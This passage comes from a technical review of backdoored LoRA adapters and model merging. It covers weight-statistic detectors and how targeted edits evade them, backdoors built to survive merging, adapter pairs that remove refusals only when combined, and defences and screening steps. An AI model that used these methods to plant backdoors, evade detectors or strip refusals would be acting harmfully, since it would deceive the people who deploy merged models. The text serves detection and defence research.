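Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who could train their own copy of the classifier and adjust an adapter to fool it. Random noise never worked, but targeted changes sometimes did, though they could weaken the backdoor. In one setting, 34% of the altered adapters evaded detection while their backdoors still worked 94% of the time. In another, all of them evaded detection, and the backdoors worked 46% of the time. Accuracy on the ordinary task stayed at about 97% in both settings, so a user would not have noticed any loss, although the paper concludes that evasion significantly degrades the model's overall performance.

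### A statistic that worked on one model

The previous two studies read only attention matrices in their main experiments. Lelle computed weight statistics for the same prompt-classifying adapters as in the phrase-battery experiment, and these adapters also change the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. For each of the 196 adapted matrices, with d rows and k columns, the size of the update is

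s = ‖BA‖ / √(dk)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm. The division makes matrices of different shapes comparable. The detector then takes the standard deviation of s across all 196 matrices, which is large when some matrices changed much more than others.

On the 34 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, this statistic had an AUC of 1.000. It flagged every poisoned adapter, including those the phrase battery missed when its phrases included no RFC citations. The table shows results for other ranks and a larger model, with ranges in units of 10⁻⁵.

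| Base model | Rank | Clean, poisoned adapters | Clean range | Poisoned range | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 3, 3 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 | 4, 30 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 3, 3 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 4, 19 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.645 |

The margins are thin even where the AUC is perfect. At rank 16 on the small model, the lowest poisoned value is only 1% above the highest clean one. The cut-off also depends on rank. A cut-off of 10.52 misses all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flags all three clean adapters at rank 32. A checker can easily fix this by keeping a separate cut-off for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file normally gives its rank.

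The failure on the 7B model is more serious. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70, and the best caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The test was harder because some of those adapters had only three to seven poisoned examples and an unreliable backdoor, but that doesn't explain the result. Three adapters with 15 poisoned examples responded to the trigger 96% of the time on average, and their mean value was 6.13, the same as that of the clean adapters.

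The main cause was the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. All adapters trained with seed 1 fell between 5.73 and 6.00, and all those trained with seed 42 fell between 6.23 and 6.42, whether poisoned or not. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the small model, but by only about a quarter of one standard deviation on the 7B model. Training more clean adapters would give a better estimate of this noise but wouldn't reduce it.

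On Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation across matrices was nearly useless (AUC 0.556), while four other statistics, including the average size of the update, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With only six adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would also separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. A checker also has to choose the statistic before knowing which adapters are poisoned, and these results give no reliable way to choose.

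#### Size or concentration?

Lelle rejects the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction. On the small Qwen model, measures of size worked best, while most measures of concentration did little better than guessing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found almost the reverse.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In Lelle's own tests, entropy in the feed-forward matrices was lower in poisoned adapters, as the concentration idea predicts, and had an AUC of 0.917. The choice of clean adapters probably matters too. Lelle's were trained on the same data and with the same settings as the poisoned ones, so a 2% or 3% increase in the size of some updates was visible. The other team's clean adapters came from eight different datasets, and ordinary differences in size between them could easily hide that increase.

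The size statistic is hard to use in practice because the training data and the number of steps both affect the size of an update. A checker would need to compare the adapter with clean ones trained in nearly the same way, which is seldom possible for a downloaded file.

Lelle also tested which matrices the backdoor used. During a run on prompts with the trigger, Lelle replaced the poisoned adapter's internal results with those from a clean adapter, four neighbouring layers at a time. Without any replacement, the attack succeeded on 73% of prompts. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut that to 3%, while replacing the output of the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%. The backdoor in this adapter therefore relied mostly on the feed-forward blocks. The test compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, but it is a reason to distrust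 a screen that examines only attention matrices.

### Reading what an adapter was trained to do

Paul looked for harmful preferences instead of backdoors. Besides the ten harmless adapters and the eight trained to prefer harmful answers, he trained six to prefer unhelpful ones. For the query and value matrices in all 28 layers, he measured how large and how concentrated the update was. He measured its direction by comparing its main output patterns with those of an average harmless adapter, then combined all the measurements in a logistic regression.

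The classifier separated harmless from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00. It also distinguished adapters trained towards harmful answers from those trained towards unhelpful ones with an AUC of 1.00, though on a test set of only five adapters. The second result is more interesting because both groups were trained with the same method and settings and differed only in their data, so the classifier must have detected something about what the adapters had learned. The direction measurements had the most influence on its output, about 30 times as much as the size measurements, which mainly reflected how long the training had lasted.

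In the first result, the classifier could have separated the harmless adapters from the rest by recognising the training method, without learning anything about harm. The harmless adapters were trained to imitate good answers, while the altered ones were trained on pairs of answers using direct preference optimization (DPO). Paul did not include adapters trained with DPO on the normal, unreversed preferences.

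Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of HEx-PHI requests that drew a harmful answer. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between harmless adapters, which scored near 0.001, and altered ones, which scored near 0.999, so the score can't rank altered adapters by how dangerous they are. Adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near 0.999, although they gave harmful answers to only 15.3% of requests, compared with 11.2% for harmless adapters.

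Within the group trained on harmful answers, the size of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance. This is expected, because longer training increased both. Update size could help estimate severity when the kind of training an adapter went through is known, but it rarely is for a downloaded file.

Paul then applied the classifier to the broken adapters he had built without training. It scored every one of them as more harmless than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Broken adapters are a strange test case, but the result matches PEFTGuard's on AdaLoRA. A classifier can give a confident but wrong score to an unfamiliar type of adapter, so a low score is reassuring only if the training set included adapters made in the same way. Paul proposes a separate detector for each known method, plus a general check for anything unusual.

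All of these studies used adapters that researchers had damaged on purpose. None tested whether weight statistics reveal the accidental loss of refusals that can follow training on harmless data. Accidental damage has no poisoned examples to distinguish it, and Paul expects unplanned changes to be harder to detect than deliberate ones.

### When only the merged weights are available

Every detector above starts from ΔW. Someone who downloads a merged model has only the sum W₀ + ΔW. To recover ΔW, they must get a copy of W₀ from a source they trust and subtract it. In forensic work, this copy is called the reference checkpoint.

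Even with a perfect reference, the recovered difference differs from the original adapter because rounding during the merge adds small errors in every direction. The difference no longer has a rank of 16, and its smaller singular values are partly noise. In the 16-bit merge of Nemotron described earlier, the surviving change pointed in a very different direction from the trained one. A detector calibrated on adapter files would need recalibrating on differences recovered from merged models.

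If the author merged several adapters, the difference contains only their total. Suppose the author merges the backdoored update from the example, with singular values of 8, 1, 1 and 0.5, with a larger harmless one whose values are 20, 18, 17 and 15. If their directions are all at right angles, the total has all eight values. Its top share is 20/80.5, or 0.25, compared with 0.76 for the backdoored update alone. The high top share that exposed the adapter is gone, although the total still contains the backdoored update.

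*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how much a reference can reveal. The paper studies edits made directly to a base model's weights. There was never a separate adapter to inspect, so the investigator is in much the same position as someone with a merged model. One edit to Phi-2 changed roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position.

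The edit had no visible effect on those prompts, but it showed up clearly when Tanveer subtracted the original weights from the edited ones. For each row of a changed matrix, he measured how many standard deviations its change lay above the average for all rows. His rule flags anything above 3, and the largest change in the edited Phi-2 was at 226.

However, a large change is not always harmful. Tanveer also compared two LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one backdoored and one benign. Each changed 196 matrices. The largest row change was 14.6 standard deviations above average in the backdoored model and 14.1 in the benign one, and the rule flagged both. Subtracting the reference shows where a model has changed, but deciding whether the change is malicious requires either a classifier trained on comparable examples or tests of the model's behaviour.

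Without a reference, Tanveer's scanner skips the weight comparison and has to run the model. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, looks for unusual internal vectors, and checks the outputs for suspicious requests to use tools, such as opening a program or downloading a file. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean. The results for 22 models were:

| Models | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
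|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A user who rejected only the models labelled backdoored would have caught four of the five backdoored models and kept all the clean ones. Rejecting the suspicious ones too would have left no models at all. The scanner never cleared a model, so it can provide evidence that a model is backdoored but can't certify that it is safe. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, so the four detections overstate how well it would do on new ones. The strongest label depends on suspicious actions in the output, so it could miss other kinds of backdoor.

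The reference weights should come from the base model's developer, along with a checksum to show that the copy is intact. If the publisher of a merged model also supplies the "original", both files could contain the same backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would cancel it out. A checksum supplied with the suspect model shows only that the download matches what its publisher uploaded. If the publisher also offers the adapter as a separate file, it is safer to screen that file and do the merge oneself.

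## How existing flaws carry over into a merged model

Merging a single adapter at full strength carries over any flaw it has, except for what rounding erases. Combining several components is less predictable because each update is usually scaled down and added to the others, so a flaw in one may survive, weaken or disappear. This matters most for flaws that screening missed, because a user might hope that merging would dilute them.

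### Why some flaws survive shrinking

At a merging weight of 0.3, a common choice for task arithmetic, the combination contains 30% of the harmful update. This doesn't mean that a backdoor works 30% of the time. On a prompt with the trigger, the model gives each possible answer a score, and the planted answer wins if it scores higher than the normal one. As a rough approximation, its lead is

lead = λa + c − b

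where b is the base model's preference for the normal answer, a is what the harmful update adds to the planted answer at full strength, and c is what the other updates contribute. Suppose b = 4, and compare two invented backdoors:

| Backdoor | a | Lead alone | Lead at λ = 0.3 | Lead at λ = 0.3 if c = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 6 | −1 | −4 |
| Strong | 20 | 16 | 2 | −1 |

When a checker tests the adapters separately, both backdoors have a 100% attack success rate. At a weight of 0.3, only the strong one still works. With c = 0, the strong backdoor works at any weight above 4/20, or 0.2, while the weak one needs a weight above 0.4. A checker who has found a trigger can measure this margin by lowering the adapter's coefficient until the planted answer stops appearing.

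The value of c depends on how much the other updates overlap with the backdoor. It is near zero if they barely respond to the trigger, but they can also oppose the backdoor or reinforce it. Real models have nonlinear steps between layers, so the lead won't follow a straight line as λ changes. Weakened refusals behave similarly, but b varies between requests, so compliance tends to fall gradually as the weight shrinks.

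In experiments on image classifiers, existing flaws sometimes carry over into the merged model and sometimes don't. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written labels. They used existing methods to put backdoors into one fine-tuned model, then merged it with clean ones. The backdoors worked well before the merge, but their attack success rate fell below 20% afterward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to small merging coefficients.

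They then designed a backdoor to work whether the coefficient was small or large. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in the merged model, although the attacker had contributed only one component. They considered several merging methods, including simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and others that choose coefficients from data. Dilution therefore gives some protection against an attacker who didn't plan for merging, but little against one who did.

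The planted behaviour could also appear in a task that the attacker's model was not meant to perform. In one example, the attacker contributes a classifier for everyday objects and plants the label "stop sign", which belongs to another contributor's traffic-sign task. The merged model then classifies a speed-limit sign with the trigger on it as a stop sign. A screen that tested the attacker's model only on everyday objects would miss this.

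### Measuring a backdoor as a vector

To separate a backdoor from the rest of an update, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, fine-tuned the same base model twice for the same task, once with the backdoor and once without. The difference between the two sets of weights is the backdoor vector:

v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The backdoored model's update is then the clean update plus v. This makes dilution easy to calculate. In one of their tests, Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones trained for the same task. The result is

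θ = θ₀ + 0.1 · (τ₁ + … + τ₁₀) + 0.1 · v

where τ₁ to τ₁₀ are the ten updates without the backdoor. Updates for the same task have a lot in common, and the average keeps the common part at full strength. Only one model has the backdoor, so a tenth of v remains. This explains why Pawlak and colleagues consider same-task merging the harder case for an attacker.

The same formula shows that averaging doesn't dilute a flaw that all the components share. If ten fine-tunes all weaken refusals in the same way, their average does too.

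Some other merging methods dilute a backdoor less than plain averaging does. Suppose the backdoored model changes one weight by +4 units, and TIES trims the other nine models' changes to that weight to zero. Plain averaging would reduce the +4 to +0.4, but TIES averages only the nonzero entries, so it keeps the full +4 before multiplying by λ. A backdoor made of a few large changes could survive TIES better than averaging, although TIES would trim away one made of many small changes.

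When Pawlak and colleagues added the backdoor vector v to a clean model at increasing strength, the attack success rate rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore does not measure how much of a backdoor remains after a merge.

Pawlak and colleagues also measured how one backdoor affects another. Adding a second backdoor vector made the first attack more successful, especially when the two differed only in the random seed or in the position of the trigger on the image. The effect was smaller when the backdoors had different target labels or came from different tasks. Clean updates could weaken a backdoor, but an attacker can strengthen one by combining several backdoor vectors, which let even a simple backdoor survive merging with nine clean models in their experiments.

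Computing v requires a clean version of the same model, which someone checking a downloaded adapter rarely has, so the method is mainly useful for research on which backdoors survive merging. A checker can still vary the strength of the whole adapter, but that also changes its useful behaviour.

### Backdoored adapters for language models

Liu and colleagues, who described the adapter that promoted one company, also tested dilution in language models in the same 2024 paper. They took a maths adapter and a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B, put a backdoor in one, and merged the two. The backdoor was meant to make answers about OpenAI mention Amazon, and the table shows how often they did.

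| Adapter with the backdoor | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 92.5% | 80% |
| Coding | 85% | 55% |

These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 test questions. The fall from 92.5% to 80% would then be a difference of five answers and could be chance, but a fall from 85% to 55% is less likely to be. A second backdoor, which made answers about Joe Biden more negative, also weakened. In the coding adapter, it lowered a 100-point positivity score by 43 points before the merge and by 18 afterwards.

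Liu and colleagues added the two adapters' A matrices together and did the same with their B matrices. The product of these sums contains both updates at full strength, plus the cross terms described earlier, so shrinking can't explain the losses. The backdoors must have weakened because the other adapter or the cross terms interfered with them, which corresponds to a negative c in the formula above.

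*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2025), a larger follow-up study by much of the same team, merged backdoored adapters with harmless ones for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All the merges added the adapters' weights without further training. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, giving negative answers and refusing ordinary requests. The backdoors worked almost perfectly before merging.

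After the simplest kind of merge, the average attack success rate on Llama was 55% when the harmless adapter was trained for commonsense reasoning, 85% for medical questions and 96% for coding. In the commonsense merges, the average ranged from 34% to 97%, depending on which of the model's matrices the adapters changed.

How often a backdoor survived merging also depended heavily on the behaviour it planted. In the commonsense merges, the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests worked 98% of the time, compared with 41% for unwanted refusals and 28% for negative answers. This is possibly because the base model already has the knowledge to answer many harmful requests, so a small change may be enough to stop it refusing, which would correspond to a small b in the formula. If this pattern holds more generally, merging dilutes the most dangerous of the three behaviours least.

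Liu and colleagues also developed their own merging methods to preserve the backdoor. On Llama, two of these methods raised the average success rate in the commonsense merges from 55% to 96%. On Mistral, the same two reached 73% and 83%, compared with 69% for the simple merge. Results on one base model therefore don't reliably predict results on another.

On Llama, the same two methods lowered commonsense accuracy slightly, from 87.5% with the harmless adapter alone to about 85% after the merge. The coding score fell more, from 43.7 to between 34 and 35.

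In Liu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker does the merging and publishes the result as one useful adapter. A file that looks like a single adapter may therefore already be a combination. This simplifies screening in one respect, because the checker tests the backdoor after any dilution from that merge.

#### The 2026 re-test

Li and colleagues repeated the attack on newer, smaller models, using two sets of triggers and a merge in which the harmful and harmless adapters changed different matrices. Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 98% to 99% of 99 harmful prompts before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy on a reading-comprehension test fell only from 73.4% to between 72.4% and 72.5%.

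A drop of almost 90 points is far too large to be chance. However, Li and colleagues only checked the answers for stock refusal phrases, not for harmful help. They also give no separate refusal rate for prompts without a trigger, so it is unclear whether the merged model had a narrow backdoor or had stopped refusing more generally.

The study's second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, provides almost no evidence about merging. It refused only 0% to 2% of the prompts before the merge, so its attack success rate of about 95% afterwards can't be attributed to the harmful adapter. Elsewhere in the study, the unmodified model refused 74% to 82% of harmful requests from a different list. The low refusal rate before the merge may come from the prompts or the setup, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

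### Merges of ordinary models

Most people who merge models combine fine-tunes that nobody has tampered with. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, using six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 2 and one model each from the Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each base separately on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, coding and maths, then merged every pair of the resulting models, which gave ten combinations per base.

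The merged models almost never complied with plain harmful requests, with average attack success rates between 0 and 0.04. Merging did not noticeably weaken their refusals.

The components also almost never complied with the same requests before the merge. Each had gone through its training data only once, at a low learning rate. Fraser and colleagues trained for longer on Dolly, one of the five datasets, and found much higher compliance. The results from Zhe and colleagues therefore support only the conclusion that merging two lightly trained models with intact refusals usually preserves them. They don't show that merging repairs a component that has already lost its refusals, or that larger combinations are equally safe.

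#### Weaknesses inherited from the base

The same merged models were much less safe under attack. Zhe and colleagues searched for jailbreak suffixes on a merge of three of the five fine-tunes, then tested them on a merge of the other two. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and its last column shows the range across the five fine-tunes before merging.

| Base model | Merged models | Separate fine-tunes |
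|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.8 | 32–45 |
| Llama-2-13B | 61.3 | 29–35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.2 | 27–36 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 89.1 | 47–51 |
| Qwen-7B | 77.6 | 38–47 |
| Gemma-7B | 74.8 | 31–38 |

The merging method made little difference to the attack's success rate, which was between 58% and 68% for all six methods on merges of Llama-2-7B fine-tunes at 16-bit precision. The methods included task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES. Storing the merged weights in 8-bit or 4-bit form didn't stop the attack.

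Zhe and colleagues argue that the weakness comes from the shared base model. Their main evidence is that suffixes found on merges of one base were much less effective on merges of another. Ordinary GCG suffixes found on the base model alone also succeeded in 11% to 24% of attempts against the merges, so some attacks on the base carry over.

Their further claim, that merging itself makes the problem worse, is less certain. They searched for the suffixes on merged models, so the suffixes may suit merged models better than separate fine-tunes. A fairer comparison would search separately on each kind of model, with the same budget. The six base models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

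Even if merging doesn't make the weakness worse, an adapter screen is poorly suited to finding it, because the screens described earlier compare the base model with and without the adapter, and a weakness present in both doesn't show up as a difference. Every adapter could pass while the merged model remained easy to jailbreak. A user who plans to deploy the merged model therefore needs to attack it directly as well.

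### Limiting what carries over

Not merging a suspect adapter is safest, but a user may want to keep its useful behaviour or may have only a vague suspicion about it. Several methods try to remove the harmful part before, during or after the merge.

In their 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues took a backdoored maths adapter and removed the matrices that change the feed-forward blocks. The rate of planted mentions of Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35%, and the maths score was no lower than that of a clean adapter. In the 2025 study, Liu and colleagues removed the same part from another adapter, and its backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

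These results agree with Lelle's finding that a backdoor relied mostly on the feed-forward blocks. Removing those matrices requires no training and no knowledge of the trigger. But a third of the planted answers remained in one of the two cases, and other backdoors may be located elsewhere. An adapter would also lose any useful skill that depends on those matrices.

Liu and colleagues also trained a defensive adapter on normal answers to questions containing the trigger, and merged it with the backdoored one. With equal amounts of defensive and harmful data, the rate of planted mentions fell from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the defensive data reduced it further but did not eliminate the mentions. The maths score did not drop. The main drawback is that the user must already know the trigger, and someone who knows it usually has good reason to discard the backdoored adapter.

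**Cleaning the adapter's weights.** Safe LoRA uses the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training to define directions associated with safe behaviour. It then finds the adapter layers whose updates deviate most from those directions and projects those updates onto them. Li and colleagues applied it to about half the layers of six backdoored text classifiers, then merged the adapters into their base models. Before cleaning, each backdoor's attack success rate was 100%. The table shows the attack success rate after cleaning and the accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after, all in percent.

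| Model | Task | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | Sentiment | 100 | 95.5 | 93.0 |
| Llama-1B | News topics | 0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3B | Sentiment | 51.2 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3B | News topics | 80.2 | 91.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen-4B | Sentiment | 100 | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen-4B | News topics | 99.8 | 90.0 | 58.0 |

Cleaning with Safe LoRA removed one of the six backdoors. In the worst case, it lowered accuracy by 32 points and left the backdoor almost intact. This was a difficult test because part of each backdoor was in the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent input words, and Safe LoRA changes only the adapter. The backdoors also changed classification labels and did not involve refusals. The results show that cleaning can fail badly on an unfamiliar type of backdoor, but they don't measure how well it restores lost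 refusals.

Safety-Aware Merging sets each component's coefficient according to its estimated risk. When Zhe and colleagues tested it against their suffix attack on three base models, it lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points. A small effect is expected if the weakness is in the base model, because no choice of coefficients for the fine-tunes removes the base. The method might work better against a single harmful component, which this test did not cover.

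The best defence in the same comparison lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 11 points, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. It trains one component on 1,000 additional examples that teach the model to consider a user's intent, so only someone who can retrain a component can use it. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text had no effect.

**Subtracting a known backdoor.** Pawlak and colleagues proposed that the defender train a simple backdoor, compute its vector and subtract that vector from the merged model. They reason that many backdoors overlap, so removing a known one should also weaken unknown ones. They report that this works without knowledge of the attacker's trigger, target or data. The method requires two extra fine-tuning runs, one with the simple backdoor and one without.

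However, their evidence comes from image classifiers, where the strongest attacks resemble one another because they exploit weaknesses already present in the shared base model. Triggers and planted behaviours vary more in language models, so a vector computed from one fixed phrase might have little in common with a backdoor that responds to a topic.

**Retraining refusals.** A user can also try to repair the model after the harmful training. Li and colleagues took models with a backdoor that switched off refusals and trained them further on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct but rose from 82% to 88% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Without a trigger, both models refused every harmful request before and after the repair, so a user who didn't know the trigger could not have told which repair had worked.

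## Harm that appears only when adapters are combined

The flaws described so far existed in at least one component, or in the base model, before the merge. A combination can also be harmful even when every component has passed its own tests.

Suppose a model refuses a request as long as a number called its refusal margin stays above zero. The base model's margin is 1.0, and each of two adapters lowers it by 0.6. If the user merges them with weights w₁ and w₂, the margin is

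m = 1.0 − 0.6w₁ − 0.6w₂

Either adapter alone at full strength leaves a margin of 0.4, so the model still refuses. Both at full strength bring the margin to −0.2, and the model complies. With both at half strength, the margin is 0.4 and the model refuses.

Testing each adapter on a long list of requests can give some warning before merging, because real margins differ between requests. If the margins were spread evenly between 0 and 3, each adapter alone would make the model comply with 20% of the requests, which a checker would notice, and the two together would make it comply with 40%.

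Other interactions show no sign of harm until the adapters are combined. Models multiply some internal quantities, for example when attention compares one word with another. Suppose a harmful answer depends on the product of two quantities that are both 0 in the base model, and each adapter raises a different one to 1. The product stays 0 with either adapter alone but becomes 1 with both.

### Accidental interference

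The clearest measurements of accidental interference concern ability, not safety. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) combined four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base model solved 70.7% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Two adapters each lowered this score by about 5 points on their own, and the other two had no clear effect. Combining all four at full strength lowered it by 10.5 points, roughly the sum of the separate losses. At half strength, the combination scored 70.5%, almost the same as the base model. These results are close to how the first toy model behaves.

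Accidental safety failures occur in ordinary merges. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that leaked technical hints in response to harmful prompts. Some formally refused and then explained at length what people typically do in such situations. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would have passed those answers.

Merging doesn't generally seem to cause such failures. In the experiments by Zhe and colleagues described earlier, pairs of lightly trained harmless models kept nearly all their refusals when merged.

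Some evidence also suggests that merging rarely creates a complex new skill by accident. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied adapters that read another model's internal vectors and answer questions about them. In 23.7% of cases, an adapter trained on two tasks together could extract a secret word that the other model was hiding. Adapters trained on only one of the tasks succeeded in at most 9.5% of cases, and merges of those two adapters in at most 12.6%. Between 63% and 70% of the jointly trained update, measured by its squared size, could not be produced by any weighted sum of the two separate updates.

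This result is only partly reassuring, because a model has to learn to extract a hidden word during training, whereas it may stop refusing harmful requests just by losing a behavior it already has.

### Adapters made to fail together

Adapters designed together can have a much sharper effect than the accidental cases. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, made pairs of adapters for three models. One adapter rewrote text in a Shakespearean style and the other solved maths problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B on two public lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Ding used Llama Guard 3 and a classifier made for HarmBench to judge the answers.

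| Adapters attached | AdvBench, Llama Guard | AdvBench, classifier | HarmBench, Llama Guard | HarmBench, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 31.5 | 11.5 |
| Style | 0 | 0 | 34.6 | 10.5 |
| Maths | 0 | 0 | 19.8 | 4.0 |
| Both | 100 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 68.6 |

The requests were ordinary, with no trigger or jailbreak. On Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, each adapter alone also scored 0% on AdvBench, but the pair combined scored between 80% and 98%.

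The AdvBench percentages are consistent with a test set of 56 requests, so a score of 0% could reflect a true rate of up to about 6%. Ding made the adapters using other AdvBench requests, so HarmBench is a better test of how far the effect generalizes. The jump is smaller on HarmBench but still far too large to be chance.

Testing whether the adapters were useful would not have exposed them. On Llama3-8B, each adapter made the model better at predicting text from that adapter's subject. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 1.3 points of the base on all three models.

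To find out whether any merge would have the same effect, Ding combined each adapter with an unrelated one trained for coding. The figures appear to come from Llama3-8B with the HarmBench classifier:

| Adapters attached | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Style | 0.9 |
| Maths | 1.6 |
| Coding | 16.0 |
| Coding and style | 16.4 |
| Coding and maths | 4.3 |
| Style and maths | 60.5 |

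Neither mismatched pair produced the effect, so it depended on the particular combination, although the control was small, with only one unrelated adapter tested on one model. The single-adapter results are just as important for screening, because a before-and-after comparison of each adapter would have flagged the harmless coding adapter, which nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers, and passed the two that were dangerous together.

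Inspecting the weights did not help much either. Ding scored the adapters with the measurement behind Safe LoRA, the cleaning method described earlier. The colluding adapters mostly scored between a harmless adapter and a harmful one, but those two scores were too close to tell apart reliably. PEFTGuard, the classifier by Sun and colleagues, labelled both colluding adapters benign. This is only weak evidence against weight inspection, because PEFTGuard's training data contained nothing similar.

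Ding gradually increased the strength of each adapter and measured how probable the model made harmful answers and refusals. With one adapter, refusals stayed about as probable as in the base model, but harmful answers became somewhat more probable. This may be a warning sign, so a checker could measure these probabilities as well as read the answers. Nobody has shown that this distinguishes colluding adapters from ordinary ones, which may shift the same probabilities.

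#### Altered models that a comparison would catch

The TrojanMerge attack had similar results with complete fine-tuned models, but its component models were easier to spot. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered two models from each of three families and merged each pair. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the 520 requests in AdvBench for single models before and after the alteration, and for the merged models.

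| Family | First model | Second model | Originals merged | Altered models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 → 26.3 | 8.1 → 29.0 | 1.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 → 23.3 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 → 23.1 | 21.9 → 26.2 | 24.0 | 85.4 |

Merging the original models did not make them less safe, while merging the altered ones produced harmful answers to 72% to 85% of requests. Even when used alone, three of the six altered models had rates of harmful answers more than 20 points higher than the originals, although Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the altered models as about as safe. A before-and-after comparison on 520 requests would easily detect a rise that large. It would have flagged both Llama 2 models and one of the Llama 3 models, and one flagged component is enough to stop a merge.

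The Mistral pair would probably have passed that comparison, because neither model's change was clearly larger than chance. But the alteration also lowered the two models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%. All six altered models lost between 5 and 16 points, so an ability test alongside the safety test would have flagged every pair.

Both comparisons need the unaltered model. A downloader can get it if the suspect file is presented as a copy of a well-known model, but not if it is presented as a new fine-tune. Ding's adapters also show that a combined attack can leave neither sign.

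Backdoors can also stay hidden until components are merged. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made components whose attack success rate was no better than random guessing before the merge and nearly 100% afterwards.

### How many combinations there are

Testing every pair of adapters in a repository of 10,000 would require 49,995,000 tests, because n adapters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. At one minute per test, one machine would need about 95 years. Testing every set of three would require about 167 billion more tests.

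An adapter normally fits only one base model, which reduces the number of possible combinations. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the base model with the most public adapters at the time. After filtering, they had 958 adapters, which still make 458,403 pairs.

Even a small collection of adapters can be combined in many ways. Ten adapters make 45 pairs, but 1,013 combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ − 1 − 10). Researchers who study merging face the same problem. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 public fine-tunes for each base model and tested 15 random subsets of each size, although there are 924 ways to choose six of the 12.

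Testing every pair would not show that larger sets are safe. In the toy model, ten adapters that each lower the margin by 0.11 bring it from 1.0 to −0.1, while any nine of them leave it at 0.01. Ding also made sets of three and four adapters for Llama3-8B. With only one adapter from a set, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of HarmBench requests on average, compared with about 65% with the full set.

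Ding concludes that checking adapters one at a time can't secure a repository, and that checking every combination is infeasible. Both points are sound for a repository, which doesn't know which adapters its users will merge. But someone who combines three adapters into one model only needs to test that model.

### Testing the merged model

The test of a combination can reuse most of the earlier screens.

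1. Build the combination with the exact adapters, weights, merging method and numerical precision planned for use.
2. Send the same harmful and harmless requests to the base model, to each component and to the combination.
3. Compare the combination with the base model to decide whether to use it, and with its worst component to see whether merging added harm.
4. Repeat any trigger search on the combination, because a backdoor like the ones Wang and colleagues made can't be found in the components.

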